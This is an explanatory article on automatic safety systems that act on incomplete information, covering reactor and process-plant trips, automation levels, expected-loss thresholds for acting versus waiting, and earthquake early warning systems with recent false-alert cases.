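# Automatic safety systems that must act quickly on incomplete information

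## What an automatic safety system has to decide

An automatic safety system monitors a process for signs of danger and, when it finds them, stops the process or moves it to safety. Examples include reactor trips, emergency brakes in cars, engine protections on ships, implanted defibrillators and collision avoidance equipment in aircraft. Most of these systems rarely act, but when they must, they have only seconds, and the measurements they depend on may be wrong, late or missing. Their designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system will do when the evidence is poor, and whether it may act without its operators' input or override them.

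### One trip, second by second

A steel vessel in a chemical plant normally runs at 10 bar and would rupture at 15 (the figures are illustrative). At second 0 a control valve on the inlet sticks open, and the pressure starts rising by a tenth of a bar each second. The designers have set the limit at 12 bar, which the pressure crosses at second 20. The sensor takes two seconds to register this. The logic solver, a small dedicated computer, takes one more to compare the reading with the limit, and at second 23 it signals a shutoff valve to close. The valve takes nine seconds to close, so the inlet is shut by second 32 and the pressure stops rising a little above 13 bar.

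Engineers call an automatic shutdown like this one, triggered when a measurement crosses a limit, a trip. It is one kind of protective action; others include braking a car and steering an aircraft away from another. Without the trip, the vessel would have burst at second 50. The valve needs nine seconds, so the last safe moment, the latest time at which a protective action can still prevent the harm, was second 41. The system acted at second 23, so it could in principle have waited another 18 seconds to see whether the pressure would fall on its own.

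The time available to act is usually measured as the process safety time, but engineers do not all count it from the same point. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of equipment users, counts it from the failure in the process or its controls, which gives 50 seconds in this example. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) counts it from the trip point, because nobody may know when the original fault began, and gets 30 seconds. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, divides the longer period into the time to trip and the time left for the safety function to work. Under any of these definitions, the sensor, logic and valve have to finish within the 30 seconds after the trip point.

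Our system responds in 12 seconds, which satisfies a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of the time available. Dearden finds that rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how equipment ages. Valves stick as deposits build up, and sensors grow sluggish. If the whole chain slowed by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, it would take 2.7 times as long after ten years, or more than 32 seconds, and the vessel would burst even though every component still worked.

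Closing the inlet brings the vessel to a safe state, which is the goal of a protective action. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants (IEC, 2003) describes two complications. Some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process, and several units that each reach a safe state may together create a new hazard, for instance by all venting to the same flare at once. The edition that replaced it, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), describes the aim as a system that can be "confidently entrusted to achieve or maintain a safe state."

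The system can make two kinds of error. It can close the valve when the vessel is in no danger, which is called a false trip or spurious trip, or it can fail to close the valve in time when the danger is real, which is called a missed danger. Each false trip interrupts production and has to end in a restart, so the 2003 edition of IEC requires designers to state the highest rate of spurious trips they will allow, even though IEC classes the hardware faults that cause them under "safe failure."

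### When the information is not enough

In the example the sensor was right and there was only one thing the reading could mean. Information can fall short of that in at least four ways:

- A sensor is silent: the cable to the pressure transmitter breaks and the reading vanishes.
- Sensors disagree: two transmitters on the vessel read 11 bar and a third reads 14.
- A reading is ambiguous between two causes: during takeoff, a blown tire produces symptoms much like those of a failed engine.
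- Nobody foresaw the situation: closing the inlet also cuts off the liquid that was cooling a reaction inside the vessel, and the specification does not mention the combination.

The system can at least detect when a device goes silent or when devices disagree. The 2003 standard sets the required response to a detected fault according to how much depends on the faulty part. If a second device can still do the job, the plant may keep running while someone repairs the first within a set time. If the protection depends wholly on the faulty part, and that part stands by for emergencies, the plant may keep running only under temporary measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the lost protection did. If the faulty part was continuously keeping the process safe, the process must go to its safe state.

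The standard remedy for disagreement is voting, in which the system acts only when a set number of redundant sensors agree that action is needed. Under two-out-of-three voting, the readings of 11, 11 and 14 bar do not trip the vessel. That is correct if the third transmitter is faulty, but it misses a danger if the third is the only one working. Voting also assumes that sensors fail independently. If the same deposit clogs the lines to all three, they agree on a wrong reading. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts at once.

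Ambiguous readings and unforeseen situations are harder to detect than instrument faults, because they can arise when every instrument is working and no diagnostic test will flag them. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a chapter on how people and machines can divide control, illustrates this with the takeoff case, in which pilots may be unable to tell whether an engine has failed or something else has happened, and they hesitate. A computer working from the same symptoms may not hesitate, but it has the same difficulty identifying the cause.

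### Time available and time needed

How urgent a situation is depends on how much time is left before the last safe moment and how long a person would need to do something useful. Thirty seconds is plenty for a driver who only has to press a pedal but very little for a control room crew that must first work out which of a dozen alarms matters.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, breaks the human side into steps in the method it uses to estimate how often reactor crews will fail. Someone has to detect the cue, understand what it means, decide what to do and carry the decision out; where several teams are involved, they also have to coordinate. The method then works out two probabilities. One, P_c, is the chance that the crew gets a step wrong even with adequate time. The other, P_t, is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. The overall chance of failure is

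P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

Suppose a crew would make a mistake in one attempt out of a hundred with ample time, but would run out of time in one attempt out of five. Then P, the probability that the crew fails, is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or about 21 percent, nearly all of it from running out of time. Better training in diagnosis would barely reduce P unless it also made the crew faster.

P_t depends on both the averages and the spreads of the two times. Analysts often use a single figure for the time required, and *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that this can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions. If a typical crew finishes with only a few seconds to spare, many crews will not finish in time.

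The time available varies widely between fields. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) gives figures for aircraft and cars. The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, issues its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and pilots are supposed to respond within 5 seconds. The ground proximity system gives its most urgent warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds ahead, to a driver with far less training than a pilot. If an engine fails during takeoff, close to the speed beyond which the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognize the alert, analyze it, decide, and pull back the throttles.

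Designers can also shorten the time a person needs to respond. TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, so the pilot can skip most of the work of understanding and deciding. An alert that only warned of a nearby aircraft would leave all of that work to the pilot.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about automatic protection often treat "should the machine step in?" as one question. It contains at least three.

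With 18 seconds available, the vessel's protection system could trip at once or gather more readings. It needs a rule for when the evidence stays inconclusive. The fault-warning rule keeps the process running unless danger has been shown, while the safety-preservation rule shuts it down unless safety has been shown. For US reactors, NRC design criteria apply something close to the safety-preservation rule to faults in the protection equipment itself. They require a protection system to fail into a safe state, or into another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable.

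A safety system can wait briefly when one limit is crossed and act immediately when a higher one is. PTQ describes a British refinery where a steam system could overheat if it lost its cooling spray. Engineers considered two temperature limits. Crossing the lower one starts a delay, during which the ordinary controls may recover, and crossing the higher one, at 400°C, trips the system immediately. In computer simulations, the delay avoided needless shutdowns after the milder failures. After a total loss of spray, the temperature quickly passed both limits, and the time left looked sufficient for a safety function that PTQ estimates would need 15 to 60 seconds, subject to confirmation by the instrument engineer. The next section shows how to calculate how strong the evidence must be before acting is better than waiting.

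Some automatic safety systems only warn the operator, while others can act directly. TCAS only advises pilots and cannot move the controls. An automatic system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up. It does nothing more if the pilot pulls up vigorously, but it takes control and flies the maneuver if the pilot does not respond. Ed Marszal, an engineer who heads the consultancy Kenexis, says in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that the standards committee for process plants has long argued over whether an alarm that prompts an operator to push a button counts as a safety function. He thinks it does not, but the 2003 standard allows human action within a safety system if the designers include the operator's reliability in their calculations.

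*Whether the operator may block the action.* An operator override is a person blocking, canceling or undoing the machine's protective action. A machine override is the machine acting without the operator's consent or against the operator's command. Final authority belongs to whichever of them prevails when they disagree. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) shows that final authority is separate from direct action, using the example of a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car comes up from behind. The car can resist "softly", by stiffening the steering wheel so that a determined driver can still push through, or "hard", by ignoring the driver's steering for a while. The car acts directly in both cases, but the driver keeps final authority only in the soft one.

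An automatic safety system might step in because the operator has failed to do something necessary or is doing something dangerous. Braking for a distracted driver supplies a missing action, whereas blocking a lane change cancels one the driver chose.

In a process plant, operators have more power to start a shutdown than to stop one. The 2003 standard normally requires an emergency stop that works independently of the logic solver, so a person can always start a shutdown. Once the system has tripped, it normally has to stay tripped until someone resets it. The dispute is over whether a person should be able to hold off an automatic shutdown.

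An automatic safety system's decisions constrain one another. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer can make fewer mistakes about the traffic by judging at the latest possible moment, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. A system that waits for better evidence may leave too little time to do anything except act by itself.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and a colleague devised what became the standard scale for describing how much a computer does and how much it leaves to a person. The version below includes a step that Inagaki and two colleagues added in 1997.

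| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 6.5 | Acts as it announces what it is going to do |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
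| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Level 6.5 exists because some emergencies leave no time for the operator to veto an action, and a machine that acts before informing the operator can startle them into doing the wrong thing. Inagaki gives the example of a car whose cruise control detects that the vehicle ahead is braking harder than the system's ordinary brakes can match. At level 4, the system tells the driver to brake. At level 6, it tells the driver to brake and applies the emergency brake if the driver does not respond within a set time. At level 6.5, it alerts the driver and applies the emergency brake at the same time.

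Inagaki reads the scale as leaving final authority with the person up to level 5, while from level 6 upward the person may lose it. That boundary is debatable, because a veto gives a person real authority only if they notice the message and have time to act on it. The scale also describes how an action starts and has little to do with whether a person can stop it afterwards, so a level 7 system might or might not have a cancel button. A single level also doesn't fit a whole system. TCAS gathers and analyzes its data almost entirely automatically, but it is at level 4 for choosing and carrying out a maneuver.

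### Where the positions part

Three positions on these questions have serious defenders. The first is that the system should trigger a shutdown whenever safety is in doubt, and that operators should not be able to block it. The second is that the operator should make the final decision, because the operator may have information that the sensors and the designers lack. The third favors trading of authority, in which control passes from person to machine during operation, with the transfer made when too little time remains for a person to respond.

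These positions disagree on four factual questions: whether machines do better than people in the seconds available, whether stopping is safe, whether the system is reliable when its information is bad, and what operators do when they can block or ignore it. The case for shutting down when in doubt depends most on stopping being safe, and the case for trading authority depends most on the machine doing better when time is short. The case for operator authority is strongest when the machine's information is bad and weakest if operators override it at the wrong times.

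## Acting now or waiting for more information

After an alarm, a safety system can act at once, carry on as before, or wait for another reading. Decision theorists compare these options by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. The best option has the smallest expected loss. Two systems can therefore be right to respond to the same alarm in opposite ways if their probabilities or losses differ.

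### When acting beats carrying on

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. The calculation also needs three losses, in any common unit:

- M is the loss if the system misses a real danger.
- F is the loss from a false trip.
- D is the loss that remains when the system acts and the danger is real, since protective action seldom prevents all the harm.

If the system carries on, it loses M when the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is pM. If it acts, it loses D when the danger is real and F when it is not, so the expected loss is pD + (1 − p)F. Acting is better when

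pM > pD + (1 − p)F.

Subtracting pD from both sides gives p(M − D) > (1 − p)F. Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M − D) > F, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M − D).

The term M − D is the loss that acting prevents. If the loss from a false trip is small compared with that, weak evidence is enough to justify acting.

Take a chemical plant where a false trip costs 1, a missed danger costs 100 and a timely trip prevents all the harm. The threshold is 1/101, so the plant should trip whenever the probability of danger is above about 1 percent. Now take a ship in a narrow channel whose engine protection reports low oil pressure. Stopping the engine there could put the ship aground, so a false trip costs 20, and stopping in a real emergency still leaves a loss of 10. A missed danger again costs 100. The threshold is 20/110, or about 18 percent. (All these figures are illustrative.)

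With a threshold of 1 percent, the plant effectively follows the safety-preservation rule, because it shuts down at almost any doubt. The ship comes closer to the fault-warning rule, though it too should stop its engine well before the probability of danger reaches 50 percent.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose danger is present in 1 check out of 10,000, and the alarm sounds in 99 percent of dangerous cases and in 1 safe case out of 1,000. In a million checks, there will be 100 dangerous cases, 99 of which set off the alarm, and about 1,000 false alarms. The probability of danger after one alarm is therefore 99 out of 1,099, or about 9 percent.

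That probability is above the plant's threshold and below the ship's, so the plant should trip and the ship should keep its engine running, even though both have the same alarm. Someone who mistook the alarm's 99 percent detection rate for the probability of danger would stop the ship needlessly about ten times for every necessary stop.

The effect of further readings is easier to calculate with odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99/0.001, or 990. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 10 after one alarm, and reach 98 to 1 after a second, which is a probability of 99 percent. If the second reading is normal instead, the odds fall by a factor of about 100 and the probability drops to 0.1 percent. Either result is enough to decide whether to act, for both the plant and the ship.

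This assumes the two readings are independent. If one in ten false alarms had a cause that would also falsify the next reading (a common-cause failure), two alarms would raise the probability of danger to only about 50 percent.

### What waiting costs

Suppose the ship can get another reading, but the delay lets the engine suffer more damage if the danger is real, so that D rises from 10 to 15. After one alarm, its options compare as follows:

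- Stopping the engine at once has an expected loss of 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 20, or about 19.
- Carrying on whatever happens has an expected loss of 0.09 × 100, or 9.
- Waiting, and stopping only if the next reading is also an alarm, has an expected loss of about 1.4.

Almost all of the 1.4 comes from cases where the danger is real and the ship stops late (0.089 × 15 = 1.34). The rest comes from the few cases where the next reading misses a real danger or repeats a false alarm.

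For the plant, tripping immediately has an expected loss of 0.91, all of it from false trips. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.09 plus 0.089 times the loss added by the delay. Waiting is better only if that added loss is less than about 9.

In the pressure vessel described earlier, delay does harm only if it makes the shutoff valve close too late. With M at 100, an added loss of 9 corresponds to a 9 percent chance of closing too late. The vessel had 18 seconds to spare, so in theory there was time to wait a few seconds for another reading. But if the valve may have slowed with age and nobody has tested it recently, the chance of closing too late could easily be more than 9 percent, and the plant should trip on the first alarm.

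The ship can tolerate much more delay than the plant, because one alarm does not justify stopping its engine. Waiting remains the best option for the ship until stopping would save almost nothing. The plant gains very little by waiting, since at most it avoids the expected cost of a false trip.

### As the last safe moment approaches

As time runs out, the chance to take another reading disappears, and so does the reason to wait. The remaining choice is whether to act on the evidence in hand. In many cases D is also rising toward M, because late action prevents less harm, and this raises the threshold:

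| Loss that remains if the system acts (D) | Plant's threshold | Ship's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 29% |
| 90 | 9% | 67% |
| 99 | 50% | 95% |

With a 9 percent probability of danger, the plant should trip even if tripping would prevent only slightly more than a tenth of the harm. The ship should not stop its engine at any point in the table unless it gets more evidence. A shortage of time therefore rules out waiting but does not in itself justify acting, which still has to be better than carrying on.

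The best moment to decide depends on how D grows. In the pressure vessel, closing the valve prevents the rupture at any time up to second 41, but not later. If the designers were certain of the valve's speed, the system should gather readings until just before then. When a car is about to hit an obstacle, each tenth of a second without braking increases its speed at impact, so waiting does harm from the start.

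### Earthquake early warning

Engineers have worked through this calculation in detail for earthquakes. An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves and slower S-waves that do much more damage. Seismometers near the source detect the P-waves, a computer estimates the location and magnitude, and an electronic signal, which travels faster than either wave, carries the warning. Wu, Beck and Heaton (2012), in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications*, put the time between warning and strong shaking at a few seconds to a minute or so. They argue that a machine has to decide because a person would use up too much of that time.

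*Automated Decision Procedure for Earthquake Early Warning*, by Grasso, Beck and Manfredi, bases the machine's decision on the probabilities of false and missed alarms. Wu and colleagues write the rule as acting when the probability of damaging shaking is above C_fa/(C_save + C_fa), where C_fa is the loss from a false alarm and C_save is the loss that acting prevents. This is the threshold derived above, with C_fa in place of F and C_save in place of M − D. *Expected loss-based alarm threshold set for earthquake Early Warning systems*, by Iervolino, Giorgio and Manfredi (2007), compares expected losses for a classroom, where the protective action is to shelter under the desks and a false alarm interrupts the lesson.

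Many installations are cruder. According to *Future of Earthquake Early Warning* (Wu, 2014), engineers may simply set a limit on the expected shaking and ignore most of the uncertainty in the forecast. That uncertainty can affect when an elevator should stop. California requires elevators to shut down when they measure an acceleration above 0.5 g, half that of gravity. Suppose that anything above 0.5 g is dangerous, and that a forecast is within a factor of about 1.6 of the truth two times out of three, with lognormally distributed errors. If the elevator should stop once the chance of exceeding 0.5 g reaches 1 percent, it should stop when the best estimate is only 0.16 g. With a threshold of 18 percent, it should stop at 0.32 g. Only with a perfect forecast would it wait for 0.5 g in both cases. For any threshold below 50 percent, the less certain the forecast, the lower the estimate at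 which the system should act.

Wu's own rule for elevators divides the cost of stopping by the benefit of stopping. He doesn't add F to the denominator because he counts the cost of stopping in real earthquakes as well as in false alarms. If D includes that cost, the two formulas agree.

Wu also accounts for limited time by reducing the benefit of an action that the shaking may interrupt and by giving a value to waiting for the next update. He tests both on a hypothetical four-story office building in Los Angeles, where people need 20 to 25 seconds to reach a safe place and an evacuation alarm costs as much in lost business as a fifth of the value of a statistical life. If the average warning is shorter than 6 seconds, no forecast justifies the alarm, because too few people would reach safety. Wu would instead tell people to duck, cover and hold on where they are, which takes almost no time.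 If the warning is long enough for everyone to move, a less certain forecast must predict stronger shaking to justify the alarm, because a better forecast will arrive soon.

To keep the computation manageable, Wu assumes that the next update will reveal exactly how strong the shaking will be. He acknowledges that this overstates the value of waiting and may lead to too many missed dangers. He corrects for this by assuming that updates come less often than they do, for example every three seconds instead of every second. He also assumes that an action is irreversible once it starts. That suits an evacuation, but a train that has slowed down can speed up again, so slowing it early does less harm if the shaking turns out to be weak.

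### Trains and machines that act before the shaking

Metrolink, the commuter railroad around Los Angeles, connects its automatic brakes to ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system run by the US Geological Survey. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Metrolink system would stop trains during earthquakes* (2022), if the expected shaking is weak or light, the system only notifies the train's engineer. It slows the train if the shaking would rattle windows and doors, and stops it if the shaking would break windows and topple unstable objects.

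Comparing expected losses shows why a graded response makes sense. Suppose that doing nothing in a dangerous earthquake leads to a loss of 100. Slowing the train leads to a loss of 1 if there is no danger and 40 if there is, while stopping it leads to a loss of 5 if there is no danger and 10 if there is. Slowing is then better than doing nothing once the probability of danger passes about 1.6 percent, and stopping is better than slowing above about 12 percent. A partial action that loses little in a false alarm is therefore useful when the evidence is too weak to justify a full stop.

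Since 2023, Metrolink's earthquake early warning system has covered all the tracks that the railroad owns and operates, according to Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill*. In April 2025, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, in San Diego County, halted three trains.

Stopping trains and elevators is a favorable case for acting on an earthquake alert. *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) groups it with getting under a desk, as low-cost actions with a cost ratio of 10 or more. By contrast, *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it* (2019) says an emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant may not be prudent, because a false alarm would be so expensive. In 2012, Wu and colleagues found that the existing applications of earthquake early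 warning were all cheap to activate and simple to carry out.

Users of Japan's earthquake early warnings can choose how long to wait. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues some forecasts after a single station has detected shaking, and factories use them to control machines quickly. Later forecasts combine data from several stations. The agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016) recommends the later forecasts for the general public, because lightning and similar disturbances can produce a false forecast from one station. Users who need speed may accept that risk.

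On August 1, 2016, the power supply failed at one station in Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, and its output jumped. The Japan Meteorological Agency's earthquake early warning system predicted shaking of 7, the top of the Japanese intensity scale, over a wide area, although there was no earthquake. The forecast gave a magnitude of 9.1 and disrupted some railways, according to the agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の利活用の進展と課題*. The agency responded by rejecting physically impossible readings and capping the magnitude that a single station can produce. The cap works as a rough prior, because magnitude 9 earthquakes are so rare that one enormous reading is much more likely to come from a faulty instrument.

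### How good the forecasts are

On April 20, 2026, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の内容* (2026) lists the forecasts it issued. The first estimate, 5.3 seconds after a station detected the waves, was magnitude 4.7, equivalent to about 1/30,000 of the energy the earthquake released. The estimate rose to 6.0 after 9 seconds and 6.2 after 11. A large rupture takes time to grow, so early estimates of the largest earthquakes tend to be too low.

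The public warning went out 19.8 seconds after detection, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026). The earthquake had begun about 25 seconds before the warning. In that time the S-waves, traveling at about 4 km per second, had covered roughly 100 km, about the distance from the epicenter to the nearest coast. People there who waited for the public warning had almost no time to act on it.

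Other warnings are much faster. The public warning for a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto on July 28, 2026, came 3.8 seconds after detection. The agency's tables for June and July 2026 list seven public warnings. In six of those cases, shaking reached 5-lower somewhere, the level that calls for a warning. Two other earthquakes reached that level without a public warning. The predicted strength was less reliable. For a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate in June, the warning predicted a maximum of 5-lower, but the strongest shaking was 6-upper, three steps higher.

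The agency also uses a broader measure, the percentage of its regional forecasts that come within one step of the strongest shaking in the region, for earthquakes with predicted or observed shaking of at least 4. *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況および6月3日の石川県能登地方の地震による過大予測への対応* reports a score of 78.8 percent for 2024. One magnitude 6.0 earthquake in June lowered the score. The system briefly placed it under the wrong part of the coast and therefore applied a formula meant for P-waves to its strong S-waves. The formula gave a magnitude of 7.4, and the warning covered much of the country.

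Researchers led by Sarah Minson of the USGS calculated that a typical place in California feels at least light shaking about twice a decade. An early-warning system with an excellent chance of warning about both earthquakes would probably also issue four false warnings, as PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* reports. About one warning in three would then be genuine. By the threshold formula, acting on every warning is worthwhile if it prevents more than twice as much loss in a real earthquake as it causes in a false alarm. Holding on to a table easily passes that test if the shaking would otherwise cause an injury. But light shaking rarely causes injuries, so the chance that a warning precedes real harm is well below one in three.

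### When more readings make things worse

Waiting for more data usually improves an estimate, but it can also make it worse. On October 16, 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The Japanese system's early calculations put it between about 6 and 7, but as more data arrived, the estimate jumped to 9.9. The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, as an agency official pointed out in UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停*.

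Japan's weather agency warned of the strongest possible shaking from Hokkaido to central Japan and took eight minutes to withdraw the warning. The strongest shaking recorded was 1 on Japan's seismic intensity scale. According to The Straits Times' *Japan’s weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*, fourteen trams stopped in Sapporo, as did bullet trains on part of the line west of Tokyo, though the bullet train operator said that the warning was not the direct cause.

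The agency later found two programming faults, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*. One was a missing check. Since 2020 the program had been supposed to reject data from stations more than 700 km from the epicenter, but the agency mistakenly left out this check when it updated the system in 2022. The false alert was the first public warning the agency had withdrawn since the service began in 2007, according to World Journal's *日本誤發9.9級地震速報引恐慌、新幹線急停 氣象廳致歉*.

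ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it issues an alert, which is a form of voting. On December 4, 2025, it announced a nonexistent magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, after five stations supplied misleading data. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces three of the stations' errors to the same malfunctioning communications link, one to a broken seismometer and one to local noise in a city. The five errors therefore had only three separate causes. A designer who treated them as independent and multiplied five small error rates together would have judged this alert practically impossible and overestimated the value of waiting for more stations.

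### Where the numbers come from

The calculations above assumed a prior probability of danger of 1 in 10,000, and a tenfold error in either direction would reverse one of the two decisions. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, one alarm would raise the probability of danger to only 0.98 percent, just under the plant's threshold of 0.99 percent, so the plant should keep running. If it were 1 in 1,000, one alarm would raise the probability to 50 percent, and the ship should stop its engine if it could not wait for a second reading.

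Estimates of how often a rare danger occurs can easily be wrong by a large factor. After 30,000 independent checks without a real danger, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be a hundred times lower. Situations that nobody foresaw have no record at all, and for these some theorists replace the single probability with belief functions, which can leave part of the belief uncommitted.

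The losses are no easier to establish. Wu notes that the costs and benefits of acting often come in different units, such as lost business and lives, and that finding a conversion factor is a practical problem. A system will act too readily if its designers overestimate the benefit of acting, and not readily enough if they underestimate it. Elevator rules suggest how much the answers can vary. Japan requires elevators to stop at 0.08 to 0.15 g, depending on the building and the elevator's position, while California's limit is 0.5 g. A passenger stuck between floors would probably also choose a different limit from one in a damaged shaft.

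Some researchers try to avoid converting every consequence into a single unit such as money. *Developing a risk-informed decision-support system for earthquake early warning* (2021), which deals with a critical seaport, weighs several criteria side by side in deciding whether to issue an alert. In *Towards Performance-Based Earthquake Early Warning*, Minson sets a target, an acceptably high probability that users receive an alert before the shaking passes a critical level. She then calculates which alert criteria would meet the target and how many unnecessary alerts they would produce. Users can understand such a target more easily than a price on a life, but somebody still has to decide how many unnecessary alerts are worth one timely warning. A factory that pays for each unnecessary shutdown and the neighbors whom a missed danger would harm have different interests in that decision.

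## The case for shutting down on doubt and keeping operators from blocking it

In nuclear power and the more hazardous process industries, safety engineers usually settle that conflict in favor of the neighbors. They hold that a plant should shut down whenever its safety is in doubt, and that the people running it should not be able to prevent this. Their main reason is that a stopped plant is normally much safer than a running one in trouble, which makes a false trip cheap by comparison. If a missed danger at a reactor costs 10,000 times as much as a false trip, and a trip prevents nearly all of the harm, the threshold for acting is about 0.01 percent. (Some stops have themselves caused harm, and the argument is weaker wherever that is likely.)

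Designers have a separate reason for keeping operators out of the decision. They had years to work out what should happen when a measurement crosses a limit, while a crew in an emergency may have a minute. Blocking a necessary shutdown may also destroy the plant, which is far worse than the production lost in a needless one.

### Inside a reactor protection system

A large reactor typically has four sensors for each important quantity, such as the pressure of its cooling water. Each sensor has its own cables, power supply and electronics, and engineers call the whole chain a channel. A channel signals for a shutdown when its reading crosses the limit, and signals from any two of the four shut the reactor down. Technicians can therefore take one channel out of service for testing, and signals from any two of the other three will still shut the reactor down. Other channels monitor neutrons,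 coolant temperature and coolant flow, so most accidents cross more than one limit.

Shutting down a reactor means inserting the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In a pressurized-water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods drop into the core within two or three seconds. A blown fuse or a power cut also drops the rods, so the reactor shuts down if its protection system loses power. Engineers call this design de-energize-to-trip.

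The method doesn't suit every protective action. Emergency cooling pumps need electricity, so most reactors have diesel generators to run them. At many plants the signal that starts the water sprays in the containment building is also designed to need power, because a false signal would drench the equipment inside.

The rules behind these designs go back to the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which its successor, the NRC, still applies. The criteria require a protection system to start automatically, keep working after any single failure, and keep its channels independent of one another. IEEE 603, an industry standard, adds that a protective action must run to completion once started. The crew can trip the reactor by hand at any time, but they cannot stop a trip partway through.

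### The period in which operators don't count

A reactor still needs cooling after a trip because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. To decide which cooling steps to automate and which to leave to the crew, designers usually set a grace period, during which they assume in the safety analysis that operators take no useful action.

In Britain the period is 30 minutes. The nuclear regulator ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, calls this a design assumption. It also advises on operator action within the 30 minutes and on departures from the assumption, so a designer can argue for an exception.

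The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set the minimum time that designers had to allow before they could count on an operator's action. That edition is now inactive. A later one, according to GlobalSpec's summary, applies to water-cooled reactors after an automatic trip and uses the minimum times to determine whether an operator may perform a step or a machine must. If the accident leaves less time than the minimum, the step has to be automatic.

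A grace period sets P to 1 in the NRC's formula for crew failure until the period ends. This is deliberately pessimistic, since many crews would do the right thing within five minutes, but it means the plant's safety does not depend on their doing so. The assumption applies only to the calculations, so a crew can still intervene during the grace period, for better or worse, unless the designers have separately prevented it.

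Some newer reactors are designed for much longer periods without operator action. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident. The US rules for advanced reactors also allow designs that rely on operators. Under eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, the design features must meet the safety criteria "when combined with corresponding human actions and programmatic controls." A company could therefore build a reactor that needs no operator in an emergency, or rely on an operator and justify doing so. The separate rules exist partly because regulators wrote the older criteria for water-cooled reactors. An earlier study for the NRC concluded that slightly more than half of those criteria could apply to other types, and that the rest needed modifying or replacing.

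### Keeping protection apart from ordinary control

A plant's ordinary control system holds pressures and temperatures near their targets. Suppose one sensor served both the control system and the trip on the pressure vessel described earlier. If the sensor stuck at 9 bar, the control system would keep opening the inlet to bring the pressure back up to 10. The trip would receive the same 9 bar reading until the vessel ruptured, so a single fault would have both created the danger and disabled the protection against it.

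Even a small share of failures that affect both the control system and the protection system makes a rupture much more likely. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in 10 years and the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the vessel ruptures about once in 10,000 years. If one control failure in 20 also disables the protection system, the vessel ruptures about once in 200 years.

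Under the general principle that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls defence in depth, no single error or equipment failure at one level of defence should spread and undermine the next. NRC guidance for research reactors and similar facilities accordingly lists the control system and the protection system as separate subsystems. Separation also has practical advantages, because engineers often alter control software to improve production, and each change to shared equipment could damage the protection. A small system that rarely changes is easier to test thoroughly, and operators who adjust the controls all day have no routine reason to touch it.

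### A weight for "unknown"

The fault-warning rule (run unless danger is shown) and the safety-preservation rule (stop unless safety is shown) give the same answer when the evidence is good. To see where they differ, an engineer needs a way to record that evidence is missing, and a single probability does this poorly. A 50 percent probability of danger can mean either that two good tests disagreed or that nobody has tested anything.

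Dempster-Shafer theory allows some of the weight to stay on "unknown." *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), from Australia's defence research organization, gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can put some weight on rain, some on no rain, and the rest on not knowing. If no weight is left on not knowing, the weights are ordinary probabilities.

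The theory then gives two figures for danger. Belief is the weight on danger only. Plausibility adds the weight on "unknown," so it includes all the weight that does not support safety.

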